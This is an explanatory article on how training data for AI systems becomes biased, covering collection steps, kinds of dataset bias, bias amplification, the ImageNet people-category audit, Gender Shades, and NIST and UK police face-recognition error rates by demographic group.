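# Biased and unrepresentative training data in AI systems

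## How data for AI is collected and where bias enters

Training data is the set of examples from which an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns. A face-recognition program learns from photographs of faces, and a chatbot learns from text. A training procedure adjusts the system, example by example, until its output fits the patterns in the data, without anyone specifying what a nurse looks like or how a polite letter ends. Gaps and slants in the examples therefore tend to reappear in the output. A speech-recognition program trained on few recordings of old people will probably make mistakes with their speech, and an image generator trained on pictures of cooks who are nearly all women will mostly produce pictures of women when a user asks for a cook.

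The Council of Europe warned in a 2026 recommendation that models trained on discriminatory data may reproduce or amplify social biases, according to CADE's *Council of Europe adopts recommendations on AI equality*. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, argue that the usual term for the problem, "biased data", covers too many different problems to help anyone solve one of them.

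Chatbots are trained on at least two kinds of data, text and human ratings, and both can be biased. Anthropic's *Model training notice* describes how the company uses both to train its Claude models. In pre-training, the model processes huge amounts of text in short chunks, or tokens, and learns to predict the next one. In post-training, people rate the model's answers, and their ratings guide further training.

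### Found data instead of a designed sample

A statistician can study a country by defining the group of interest, picking people from it at random, and asking them questions written for the purpose. Robert Groves, then director of the US Census Bureau, called the result "designed data" in *“Designed Data” and “Organic Data”* (2011). He contrasted it with "organic data", the records that accumulate as a by-product when search engines keep every query and websites store every click. Organic data is cheap and far more plentiful.

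AI developers need very large amounts of data. Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content* reports the same range for GPT-6 Astra's training text, which is the highest range on the form. Commissioning a billion photographs at a dollar each would cost a billion dollars.

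Developers collect existing material from online intermediaries, which are services that connect people with content or work, such as search engines, photo sites, social networks, web archives and platforms for paid piecework. They gather much of it by web scraping, in which a program automatically copies pages, pictures or text. Anthropic lists Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, alongside its own crawler, licensed datasets, user chats, printed texts and synthetic data generated by other AI models. Google (2026) names public educational, government, legal and research websites among the sources for Gemini.

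Groves compared the internet to a set of typewriters with some keys disabled, where nobody knows which keys. Collecting more data from it does not fill the gaps. Designed surveys also have gaps, since some people refuse to answer, but the surveyors at least know whom they asked. Developers who scrape data often take whatever is available, as *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) points out, and they may never say which population the data should represent.

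Outsiders have trouble checking what is in training data. Since August 2026 the European Union has enforced a rule that providers of general-purpose AI models publish a summary of their training content. Providers have to give sizes only in broad ranges and, to protect trade secrets, less detail on some sources than on others, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists 80 summaries that the lab's researchers found and 46 models whose required summaries they could not find. Anthropic names seven of the languages in its data but gives no share for any of them. Readers can't work out from such a summary how much of the text came from women or from Nigeria.

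### Five steps of collection

Few datasets pass through all five of these steps, and the order varies.

1. Choosing a source. The developer picks a website, an archive or an app, and with it the people who use it. Data from smartphone apps can under-represent poorer and older people, Suresh and Guttag note, because they are less likely to own a smartphone.
2. Searching or crawling the source. The developer types queries into a search engine, or runs a crawler, a program that follows links and copies what it finds. Intermediaries rank and moderate content, mostly by algorithm, as the Council of Europe's *Internet Intermediaries* page observes, so their ranking helps settle which pictures a search brings up first. A crawler also misses what sits behind a login. Anthropic's crawler skips password-protected pages and sites that ask crawlers to stay away.
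3. Filtering. Software removes duplicates, illegal material and whatever else the developer does not want. A crude rule, such as a list of banned words, can throw out harmless writing by or about one group far more often than another's.
4. Labelling. A label is the answer attached to an example, such as "nurse" for a picture or "offensive" for a post. Crowdworkers, who earn a fee per task through an online platform, supply many labels. For scraped pictures, developers often reuse the alt text, the short description in a web page's code. Labellers may misread one group or judge it more harshly, and the people who wrote the alt text were not trying to teach a machine anything.
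5. Logging users' behaviour. Clicks, purchases and conversations become examples in their turn; Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* lists chats and coding sessions, where users allow it. But people can click only on what a service shows them, so the log partly records the service's own earlier choices.

Logging can also reinforce its own bias. Suresh and Guttag describe a factory that monitors one group of workers more closely than the rest. It therefore catches more mistakes in that group, and the higher count seems to justify monitoring the group even more closely.

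### Three kinds of bias in a dataset

Representation bias means that a group's share of the data differs from its share of a reference population, the population used for comparison. If women make up 30% of the people in a photo collection and 50% of the country's population, the collection under-represents women relative to the country.

Stereotypical association means that a group appears with some trait or role more or less often than its overall share would predict. If half the people in a collection are women, women should make up about half of the people holding a saucepan. If they make up 90%, the data ties women to cooking. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2026) makes a similar distinction between unbalanced headcounts and unwarranted associations. Both terms are necessary because data with an even headcount can still contain stereotypical associations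 and cause harm through them.

Label bias means that the labels are systematically wrong, or harsher, for one group. Random mistakes matter less because they average out with enough data, while systematic mistakes about one group remain. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of credit records that count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have often borrowed informally, so the records understate how reliably their members repay.

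Suresh and Guttag use a hypothetical example to show why the cause of a bias matters. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds photographs of women until both sexes are equally represented, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that predicts who will suit a job, trained on ratings by human assessors, and it favours men. He also adds more women to the data, but this changes nothing because their ratings are biased in the same way.

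A dataset that matches the population's proportions can still contain too few examples of small groups. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard distinguish a "miniature", which copies those proportions, from "coverage", which includes every relevant group in any proportion. A group that makes up 5% of the population also makes up 5% of a miniature, and that may be too little for a model to learn from. To protect small groups, developers can require roughly equal numbers from each group, or just enough from each. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022) compares these measures and finds that equal numbers give the stronger guarantee but are harder to achieve. "Representative" can mean either a miniature or coverage, and *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) traces the long debate over the word's meaning.

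### A skewed sample or an unequal world

A dataset may show mostly male engineers because its collectors missed the women or because there were few women to photograph. Mitchell and colleagues call a systematic mismatch between data and the world "statistical bias", and use "societal bias" for objectionable social structures that the data records accurately. In their example, arrest records measure crime badly because police arrest members of some groups more readily than others. If someone could measure every crime perfectly, the data would have no statistical bias, but it would still reflect an unequal society, including that society's decisions about which acts to call crimes.

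*Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of redlining, the former practice of refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods of American cities. Redlining changed where people live, so even a flawless housing register would reflect its effects. Errors in the register would be a separate problem.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes accurate but biased data as data that "faithfully records an unjust world", and gives the example of a recruiting tool that Amazon built and then dropped. Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023), in *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, recount that the company used a decade of its own CVs, most of them from men, and that the tool discriminated against women.

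Better sampling corrects a skewed sample, but where the world itself is unequal, it only makes the data reflect that inequality more accurately. Somebody then has to decide whether the system should reproduce the inequality. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that this problem always has a technical solution.

### Compared with whom?

To judge whether data is representative, researchers usually compare it with a country's workforce, the system's users, or an equal split between groups. The choice can change the conclusion. In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. If 10% of the people in a page of image results for "CEO" are women, the page over-represents women compared with the workforce but badly under-represents them compared with an equal split. Suresh and Guttag think that the people affected should have a say in which standard applies, and add that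 data that suits Boston may not suit Indianapolis. For a program that unlocks phones by face, the sensible comparison is with the phones' owners.

The measured bias of an image generator can depend heavily on which workforce figures it is compared with. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) generated 100 images per occupation with each of four versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, the versions under-represented women by 20 to 31 percentage points relative to US workforce statistics. For example, women made up 8–20% of the "cleaners" in the images, against 46% in the workforce. But the 46% figure combines janitors and building cleaners, about 29% of whom are women, with maids and housekeepers, about 89% of whom are. The gap is 9 to 21 points if the images are compared with the first group alone, and 69 to 81 points if they are compared with the second.

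*BAFIS* (2026) compared the output of image generators with German labour statistics and found no increase in gender bias over the workforce, whereas earlier work using American statistics had found one. Two of the generators it tested, FLUX.1-dev and DALL-E 3, also drew men and women in nearly equal numbers, so the choice of statistics may not fully explain the difference in results.

### An average that hides a gap

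A low overall error rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. For example, a system might be tested on 1,000 people, 950 from group A and 50 from group B. If it makes mistakes on 2% of group A (19 people) and 30% of group B (15 people), its overall error rate is only 3.4%, even though it fails people in group B fifteen times as often.

The average can also mislead developers about what to improve. Cutting group A's error rate from 2% to 1% prevents nine or ten mistakes, while cutting group B's from 30% to 15% prevents only seven or eight. A team trying to lower the overall error rate therefore gains more by improving the service for group A, which it already serves better. Suresh and Guttag explain that teams use a single number because it lets them quickly say which model is "better". Counting errors by group reveals the gap, but 50 people are too few to measure its size precisely.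 Fifteen mistakes among 50 people would be consistent with a true error rate of roughly 19% to 44%.

### How 70% becomes 100%

Suppose 70% of the "doctor" pictures in a collection show men, and a model trained on them has to fill in the doctor's gender in new pictures that are too blurred to help. If it answers at random in the proportions of the data, "man" 70% of the time and "woman" 30%, it will be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If it always gives the more likely answer, "man", it will be right 70% of the time. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the model that never answers "woman", which makes the output more skewed than the data, an effect called bias amplification.

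Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, found that a system that identifies who is doing what in a photograph exaggerated a gender imbalance in its training data. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in only 16% of the system's predictions. The researchers then added a constraint to pull the predictions towards the training proportions, which raised the men's share to 20%.

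The strength of bias amplification depends on what other information the model can use. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) reports that when the overall frequency of each label is a better guide than anything in the example, any correction reduces accuracy. In controlled experiments, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found amplification mainly when a person's group is easier to recognise than what the model must predict. For example, a model that easily distinguishes women from men but struggles to distinguish nurses from doctors may rely on gender to predict occupation.

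Researchers measure bias amplification against different baselines. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) defines it relative to the training data, so a model that exactly reproduces a 70% skew does not amplify it. Studies of image generators often use workforce statistics instead. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that the generator Gen-4 exaggerated gender bias by about 44% relative to the US workforce, while two others, Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2, reduced it. Comparing images with the workforce does not show whether a skew was already in the training images or arose during training.

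Developers cannot simply choose the proportions in a model's output. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer who wants a generator to show women in each profession at the rate recorded in US labour statistics. Giving women that share of the training data is not enough, and no current training method makes the output match the statistics.

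### Worse service and a narrow picture

The system serves people in group B worse because it is wrong about them more often, regardless of how it portrays them. The doctor model causes a different kind of harm by giving a narrow picture of who doctors are, even if no woman loses a job because of it. Other biased output is openly demeaning.

Suresh and Guttag use a related distinction from earlier work by Solon Barocas and colleagues, between "allocative" harms, which withhold opportunities or resources from a group, and "representational" harms, which diminish an identity. Their example is a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records disproportionately often when someone searches for an African American name. The harm is allocative if lenders then discriminate against loan applicants, but even if no lender sees the advertisements, they cause representational harm by spreading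 a stereotype.

Comparing error rates by group will show when a system works worse for some groups than for others. It can easily miss when a system's images show too narrow a range of people, such as mostly male doctors, because a single image of a male doctor is not an error. The skew is visible only across many images.

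## ImageNet and its labels for people

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures. Computer scientists at Princeton University first presented it in 2009 as a way to teach computers to recognise objects. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate in the yearly ImageNet competition from about 25% to 16%, according to Luccioni and Crawford's *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (2024), and many people date the current era of AI from that result.

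About 8% of ImageNet's pictures illustrate 2,832 categories of people. Some of the category names are insults, and others, such as "debtor", describe something that no photograph can show. The team took the names from a dictionary before it collected any pictures, so these problems arose before it chose which websites to use.

### From a dictionary to a dataset

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton started in 1985. WordNet groups synonyms into sets, one for each meaning, and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. In *ImageNet*, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) planned to find 500 to 1,000 pictures each for most of WordNet's 80,000 sets of nouns.

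Taking a ready-made list from a dictionary spared the ImageNet team from choosing the categories themselves. A dictionary should include slurs because readers come across them and want to know what they mean, but that reason doesn't apply to a list of labels for photographs of strangers. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) reports that the team discarded every set of synonyms whose definition contained the word "offensive", "derogatory", "pejorative" or "slur", but this missed insults that the dictionary had not marked in this way.

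To find pictures, the team's software sent each set of synonyms to several image search engines. The engines returned at most a thousand results, so the software also sent longer queries ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Search engines at the time mostly matched the query against captions and tags, as they could not analyse what a picture showed. Only about one result in ten was right.

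Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk selected ImageNet's pictures from a pool of candidates. Each worker saw a category name, its definition, a link to Wikipedia and a batch of pictures, and clicked on the pictures that fitted the category. Several workers voted on each picture, and harder categories needed more votes. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97% confidence that a picture showed a cat, but only 83% confidence that it showed a Burmese cat. Over 50,000 workers went through more than 160 million candidate pictures.

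Independent checkers found 99.7% of the labels correct, but they checked only mammals and vehicles. The version of ImageNet in the 2009 paper had no branch for people.

### Matching faces to insults

Some of ImageNet's labels for people, such as "loser", cannot be judged from a picture the way "Burmese cat" can. Workers were asked only which pictures matched a word, not whether the word was appropriate to use. In *Excavating AI* (2019), Crawford and Paglen found a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser", a woman asleep on a plane labelled "snob" and a man eating a sandwich labelled "selfish person".

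Workers did not have to select any pictures, but people looking through a large set of candidates "feel pressured to select some images" and tend to choose the stereotypical ones, according to Kaiyu Yang, who led the later audit (Sharlach, 2020, *Researchers devise approach to reduce biases in computer vision data sets*).

The voting was supposed to catch categories that can't be judged from a picture, since people who are guessing usually disagree. It caught too few of them because an average category had over 10,000 candidate pictures, and a few were likely to get enough votes whatever the word was. Workers also agree most readily on stereotypes. ImageNet's makers give the example of "Bahamian". Nationality isn't visible in a picture, but a search for the word brings up people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, and those pictures win the vote. Asking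 for more votes would probably have made the category even more stereotypical.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the procedure narrowed the range of pictures. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* describes an attempt to rebuild ImageNet by searching the captions of LAION, a later dataset of pictures scraped from the web. Pictures within an original ImageNet category were far more alike than those in the rebuilt version of that category. The comparison is not specific to people, though.

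### ImageNet Roulette

The people categories attracted little attention for ten years. Then, in September 2019, the artist Trevor Paglen and the researcher Kate Crawford drew a lot of attention to them with ImageNet Roulette, a website that accompanied their exhibition in Milan. They had trained a model only on these categories. When a visitor uploaded a photograph, the software located any faces and the model gave each one a label.

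The app labelled the journalist Gregory Barber a nobody, "a person of no influence", Barber (2019) reports in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*. It labelled an editor at The Verge a "pipe smoker" and a "flight attendant", according to *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images* (Ruiz, 2019). People of colour often received worse labels. The reporter Julia Carrie Wong, who is biracial, received two anti-Asian slurs, Silicon Republic reported, and a Black user quoted by Ruiz received only words for his race, whichever picture he tried.

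These are anecdotes that people chose to share, and nobody counted the errors by group. The model could also only output labels from the people categories. ImageNet Roulette, which its creators called "a provocation", was good evidence of what the labels contained but poor evidence of how any commercial product behaved.

The art project did not cause the audit that preceded ImageNet's decision to remove 600,000 pictures, although Ruiz's headline credits the project with that decision. Yang and colleagues, several of whom had built ImageNet, began the audit in September 2018, blocked downloads of the full dataset in January 2019 and submitted a paper in August. They had told hardly anyone. Barber reports that Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student studying bias in ImageNet, asked for the data that year, heard nothing back and assumed that the website had technical problems. The team publicly explained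 what it had done on 17 September, five days after the exhibition opened, so the art project may well have hurried the announcement.

### What the audit removed

Yang and colleagues first removed the people categories named with offensive words, then those named with words that pictures cannot illustrate, which left few categories.

| Stage | Categories of people | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
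| Without "unsafe" categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without non-visual categories | 158 | 133,697 |

In the first round, twelve graduate students from one department marked each category as offensive, sensitive or safe. They were told to reject anything they were unsure about, and the form listed every category as offensive until a student changed the entry. By Ruiz's figures, they found 438 offensive categories, mainly slurs and profanity, and 1,155 sensitive ones. Sensitive categories, such as "orphan" and "Zen Buddhist", are harmless in themselves but can hurt when a machine applies them to a stranger. Twelve students are a small panel for such judgements. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that offensiveness is subjective and changes over time, and planned to let website visitors report further categories.

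For the second round, crowdworkers rated how easily each remaining word called up a mental image, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). Yang and colleagues mixed in 20 words with obvious answers and threw out the ratings of workers who did badly on them. Each category received about nine ratings on average, and its score was the mean of those ratings. "Hobbyist" scored 1.20, "bookworm" 3.77 and "rock star" 4.86. The team set the threshold at 4, which only 158 categories reached.

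The imageability scale comes from psychology and doesn't quite measure what a picture dataset needs. "Daughter" scored the maximum 5.0, presumably because many people can picture a daughter, although nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Unfamiliar words scored low. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, got 1.70, while "peasant" got 3.36. Words with high scores can still return stereotyped search results. "Mother" passed with 4.3, and its pictures mostly show women holding children.

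Yang and colleagues also tested how well a model could learn these categories. They trained a standard network on 700 pictures from each of 143 safe categories and tested it on 200 others. The network was right 63.8% of the time on the visual categories and 53.0% on the non-visual ones, compared with 0.7% for random guessing. Pictures in a non-visual category evidently share something a machine can learn, but often it cannot be the trait itself. The network scored 89% on "Ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, but the search engines had mostly returned ancient artefacts for that word, and the workers had accepted them.

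### Who was in the remaining pictures

Yang and colleagues then examined the people shown in the 139 remaining categories with at least 100 pictures. They started from the characteristics that American anti-discrimination law protects and kept the three they considered visible: gender, skin colour and age. They drew 100 pictures at random from each category, 13,900 in all.

Crowdworkers first decided which people in each picture looked like members of the category. They then recorded each person's perceived gender (male, female or unsure), skin colour (light, medium or dark) and age (under 18, 18–40, 40–65 or over 65). An answer counted only if at least two workers agreed on it. The team avoided face-detection software because a detector that missed some groups would have hidden the skew they were trying to measure.

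To check the workers, the team inserted pictures that it had already annotated. It scored each worker's answer by dividing the number of labels that the worker and the team both used by the number that either used. If a picture shows a Black woman and a white girl, the correct labels are dark, light, female, adult and child. A worker who mistakes the girl for an adult will leave out "child" and score four out of five, or 0.8. The team discarded all answers from anyone who averaged below 0.5.

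Women were under-represented overall, although they dominated some categories, and adults over 40 were scarce in most. On average, workers marked dark skin in only 6.2% of a category's pictures. Yang and colleagues did not compare that figure with any particular population, so it is hard to say how large the shortfall is. The stereotypes are easier to establish because they show up in comparisons between categories. Workers marked dark skin in 66.4% of the pictures of rappers and 34.5% of the pictures of basketball players. The figure for "first lady" was 51.9%, but only because most of its pictures show Michelle Obama.

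### Rebalancing by removing pictures

Yang and colleagues proposed balancing ImageNet by removing pictures rather than adding them, because new pictures of the missing groups would have come from the same skewed search engines. A user would pick a category, one characteristic and a target, such as equal numbers of men and women, and a web tool would drop pictures from the larger groups until the shares matched. Publishing the annotations would have let researchers choose their own subsets, but it could also have attached the wrong gender or skin colour to a real person.

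Balancing the pictures created a privacy problem, because someone who compared the balanced set with the full one could work out, for example, that every missing picture was labelled "male". The tool would therefore also discard 10% of the smallest group, and refuse any request that covered only one group or included a group with fewer than ten pictures.

Rebalancing can discard most of the pictures in a category. Sharlach gives the example of "programmer", where about 90% of the pictures may show men. If the category holds 1,000 pictures, 100 of them show women, and the tool keeps 90 of those. An even split then allows only 90 pictures of men, for a total of 180. A user who wants to match the American workforce, where about 20% of programmers are women, gets 90 pictures of women and 360 of men, for a total of 450. In general, if the smaller group has share *m* of *N* pictures and the user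 wants it to have share *t*, the tool keeps 0.9 × *m* × *N* / *t* pictures.

Balancing by skin colour would remove even more pictures. In a category with the average share of dark-skinned people, 6.2%, making the three skin-colour groups equal would leave about 167 of 1,000 pictures. The team ruled out balancing gender and skin colour together because too few pictures would remain. Even when balancing one attribute at a time, the tool could handle only 131 of the 139 categories for gender, 117 for skin colour and, with children left out, 81 for age.

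The balanced set also contains no new women. A model trained on it would no longer learn that programmers are men, but it would have 90 women to learn from instead of 100. Rebalancing can therefore weaken a stereotype, but it does not help a system that fails on women because it was trained on too few of them. Because the annotations stay private, outside researchers also cannot use these pictures to measure a model's error rate by group.

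### The 2021 update and its critics

ImageNet (2021) put the filtered dataset online in March 2021. The paper had described a plan to delete the unsafe categories and only flag the non-visual ones, but the update removed both. The full dataset shrank from 21,841 categories to 19,167 and lost about a million pictures. Sharlach had written a year earlier that the new release would include the rebalancing tool. The announcement did not include it, and Yang and colleagues' project page has a paper and a blog post but no tool.

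Crawford and Paglen had welcomed the clean-up as a first step, but they denied that deleting offensive words could fix the dataset. They argue that sorting photographs of strangers into kinds of person assumes, as physiognomists did, that identity and character are visible in a face, and that deleting offensive words leaves that assumption in place. Luccioni and Crawford found plenty of support for this argument in the 158 remaining categories. These include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on who is looking. "Sleeper" includes candid photographs of people asleep on trains. None of the people in ImageNet gave their consent.

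The argument is strong against labels for identity or character but weaker against "scuba diver", where the equipment is visible. Yang and colleagues partly accepted it. They wrote that a "safe" label was only inoffensive, and that inferring it from a picture might still be impossible or unethical. They also wondered whether "basketball player" should become "person interacting with a basketball".

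The deletion was also incomplete. Many pictures had several labels, and Luccioni and Crawford counted 25,593 pictures from deleted categories that remain in ImageNet under another label. Some pictures from "lover", for example, remain under "bosom". Other datasets also contained insults from WordNet. The makers of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails, had entered WordNet's words into search engines to find pictures. In *Large image datasets* (2020), Prabhu and Birhane called for similar removals from that collection.

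The update also could not change copies that people had already downloaded. Luccioni and Crawford looked at 65 image models in a popular public library and found just one trained on the 2021 version. Only 20 of the 65 were trained after the update, so one out of 20 is the fairer count. Companies had their own copies. Of the 65 models, 32 used a Google variant of the 2011 dataset, and six used a Microsoft variant that still contained the deleted categories. Paglen complained to Barber that the removal makes the biases harder to study, while the data remains in private hands.

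ImageNet's makers reply that researchers rarely used the people categories. In research papers, "ImageNet" usually means the competition's 1,000 categories, only three of which are people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The makers are right about the competition set, which helps explain why nobody examined the rest of ImageNet for so long. But their reply doesn't cover the models in Luccioni and Crawford's survey, 62 of which were trained on the 2011 dataset or a company's variant of it. Because every model in the survey used some version of the larger dataset, the survey can't show how common such models are.

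Developers often retrain ImageNet models with their own labels, so the models no longer output ImageNet's insults. Luccioni argues in *9 Ways To See A Dataset* that the associations behind those insults persist and could do harm in uses such as predictive policing. This is plausible, but she doesn't measure it.

People also appear in the competition set's pictures of objects, and about 17% of the set's pictures contain at least one face. Alexander Wong, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who has studied ImageNet, warned that a model could learn to associate Black people with the label "basketball" from such pictures. Barber considers biases of this kind more likely to reach widely used models than anything in the people categories. The 2021 update did not change the 1,000 categories. ImageNet's makers did produce a version with blurred faces, which gives the people in the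 pictures some privacy and reduces model accuracy very little, but blurring does not change which people appear with which objects.

ImageNet still provides its pictures for non-commercial research and teaching. By 2024, the filtered version was the only full one on its website. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, hosts a copy with the same 19,167 categories. Luccioni and Crawford noted that several other versions were available elsewhere, including on the file-sharing site Academic Torrents.

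## Face datasets and the groups they left out

Researchers who studied faces often took existing pictures and accepted whoever was in them, whereas ImageNet's makers started with a list of words and searched for pictures to match. The best-known face dataset made this way is Labeled Faces in the Wild, which computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst released in 2007 as a test for face recognition. It holds 13,233 pictures of 5,749 people, according to Columbia University's page for PubFig, a similar collection of public figures.

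### Faces from the news

Most earlier face databases came from studios, where researchers controlled the lighting, pose and background. Huang, Mattar and colleagues (2008) wanted pictures that nobody had staged for a computer, so they used an existing collection of captioned news photographs. The captions supplied names, and famous people appeared in several pictures, which provided the same-person pairs that a matching test needs. A standard face detector picked out the faces, so the database excluded any face the detector missed.

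Labeled Faces in the Wild consists of news photographs from the early 2000s. News editors print pictures of politicians, athletes and film stars, and most of the politicians and athletes at that time were men. George W. Bush alone accounts for 530 pictures, or 4% of the collection. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that the collection is 77.5% male and 83.5% white. It also has few children, no babies and hardly anyone over 80.

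An average score can hide a gap between groups, so a test like *Labeled Faces in the Wild* can make a poor system look good. A program that makes mistakes on 1% of white faces and 10% of all others would score about 97.5% on it. In 2014 Facebook reported that its DeepFace system scored 97.35% on this dataset, which it described as close to human performance. The dataset's home page now carries a warning that it is meant to help researchers, not to vet commercial products before release.

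### Gender Shades

Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested gender classification, in which a program labels a single face "male" or "female" without trying to identify the person. People often mistakenly cite their study as a test of face recognition.

Buolamwini and Gebru first checked two existing benchmarks and found that 79.6% of the people in IJB-A and 86.2% of those in Adience had lighter skin. They then built their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the countries' populations lie near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The researchers labelled the portraits using the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six skin types and was devised by dermatologists to predict how skin reacts to sunlight.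 They counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and a dermatologist assigned the final labels. Women with darker skin made up about 21% of the set.

In 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, with these error rates:

| System | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
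| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A 35% error rate on a question with two answers is very bad, since random guessing would be wrong half the time. The combination of sex and skin colour mattered more than either alone. Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, but nearly all its errors were on women, which a test comparing only dark skin with light would have missed.

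The study has limits. Most of the darker-skinned people in it came from Africa and most of the lighter-skinned people from northern Europe, so skin colour was correlated with differences in hair and facial features. Buolamwini and Gebru also had no access to the companies' training data, so they could not determine what caused the gap they found.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17.0% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, had higher rates of 31.4% and 22.5%. Public embarrassment probably contributed to the improvement, although the companies could also have tuned their products to a test that was now public. IBM left the general facial recognition business in 2020, and Microsoft withdrew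 its gender classifier in 2022. The 35% figure describes products from 2017 that performed a different task from the systems police use now.

### False matches and false non-matches

Face matching means judging whether two photographs show the same person. A program turns each face into a list of numbers, compares the lists and outputs a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the program treats any pair that scores above it as a match.

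A false match occurs when pictures of two different people score above the threshold, and a false non-match occurs when two pictures of the same person score below it. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out that scores are not probabilities and can't be compared between different developers' programs.

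Which type of error causes harm depends on how the system is used. A false non-match stops a traveller at a passport gate or locks a customer out of a phone. A false match can let a stranger into the phone or put an innocent person on a list of suspects. Police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking after a false match, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026.

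### NIST's results

Developers from around the world send their algorithms to NIST, which runs them on millions of government photographs that the developers never see. In its first large study of demographic effects, NIST (2019) tested 189 algorithms. False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. For some algorithms, NIST could not detect a gap in false matches.

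Algorithms have become far more accurate since, but large gaps remain. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives results for one recent algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, using the same match threshold for every country. The algorithm falsely matches two different men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons. It falsely matches two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550, which is 15 times as often, and two men born in Vietnam about once in 1,600. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the leading algorithms had changed by September but the disparities remained.

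These low rates are for a single comparison, but a police search compares one face with a whole database, or gallery, so it has many more chances to produce a false match. If the false match rate is *f* and the gallery holds *N* people, NIST gives the chance of at least one false match as 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. In a gallery of 1,000 people from the same group as the person in the picture, the Polish rate gives a 4% chance and the Ghanaian rate a 48% chance. Police would set a stricter threshold for such a search, and the formula does not fit every algorithm, so NIST also tests searches directly. With one algorithm, about 1 in 16 searches for an East Asian woman who was not in the gallery returned somebody else, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for an East European man.

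### The British police tests

The Police National Database holds about 19 million pictures of people in custody, and police across the United Kingdom search it roughly 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). They submit a picture from a security camera or a phone, and the software returns the most similar faces. In December 2025 the government published a test of this software, which is made by Cognitec.

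The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 consenting people, mostly actors and extras, with some police cadets. The laboratory added them to a gallery of about 180,000 custody pictures, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery and 3,914 for people who were not.

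With no threshold, the program ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches, but it also returns a list of strangers whenever the person is absent. The next table gives the share of people found at the strictest threshold, then the share of searches for absent people that returned a false match at each of three thresholds.

| Group | Found at 0.90 | False match at 0.85 | At 0.80 | At 0.70 |
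|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 96.9% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| White women | 92.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| Everyone | 91.9% | 0.2% | 2.7% | 32.6% |

Which group is most affected by errors depends on the threshold. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the program missed 17% of Black men. At 0.80 it missed almost nobody, but Black women had false matches about a hundred times as often as white women. Only 60 Black women took part, so their true false match rate at 0.80 could be from about 5% to 15%. Even 5% is far above the rate for white people.

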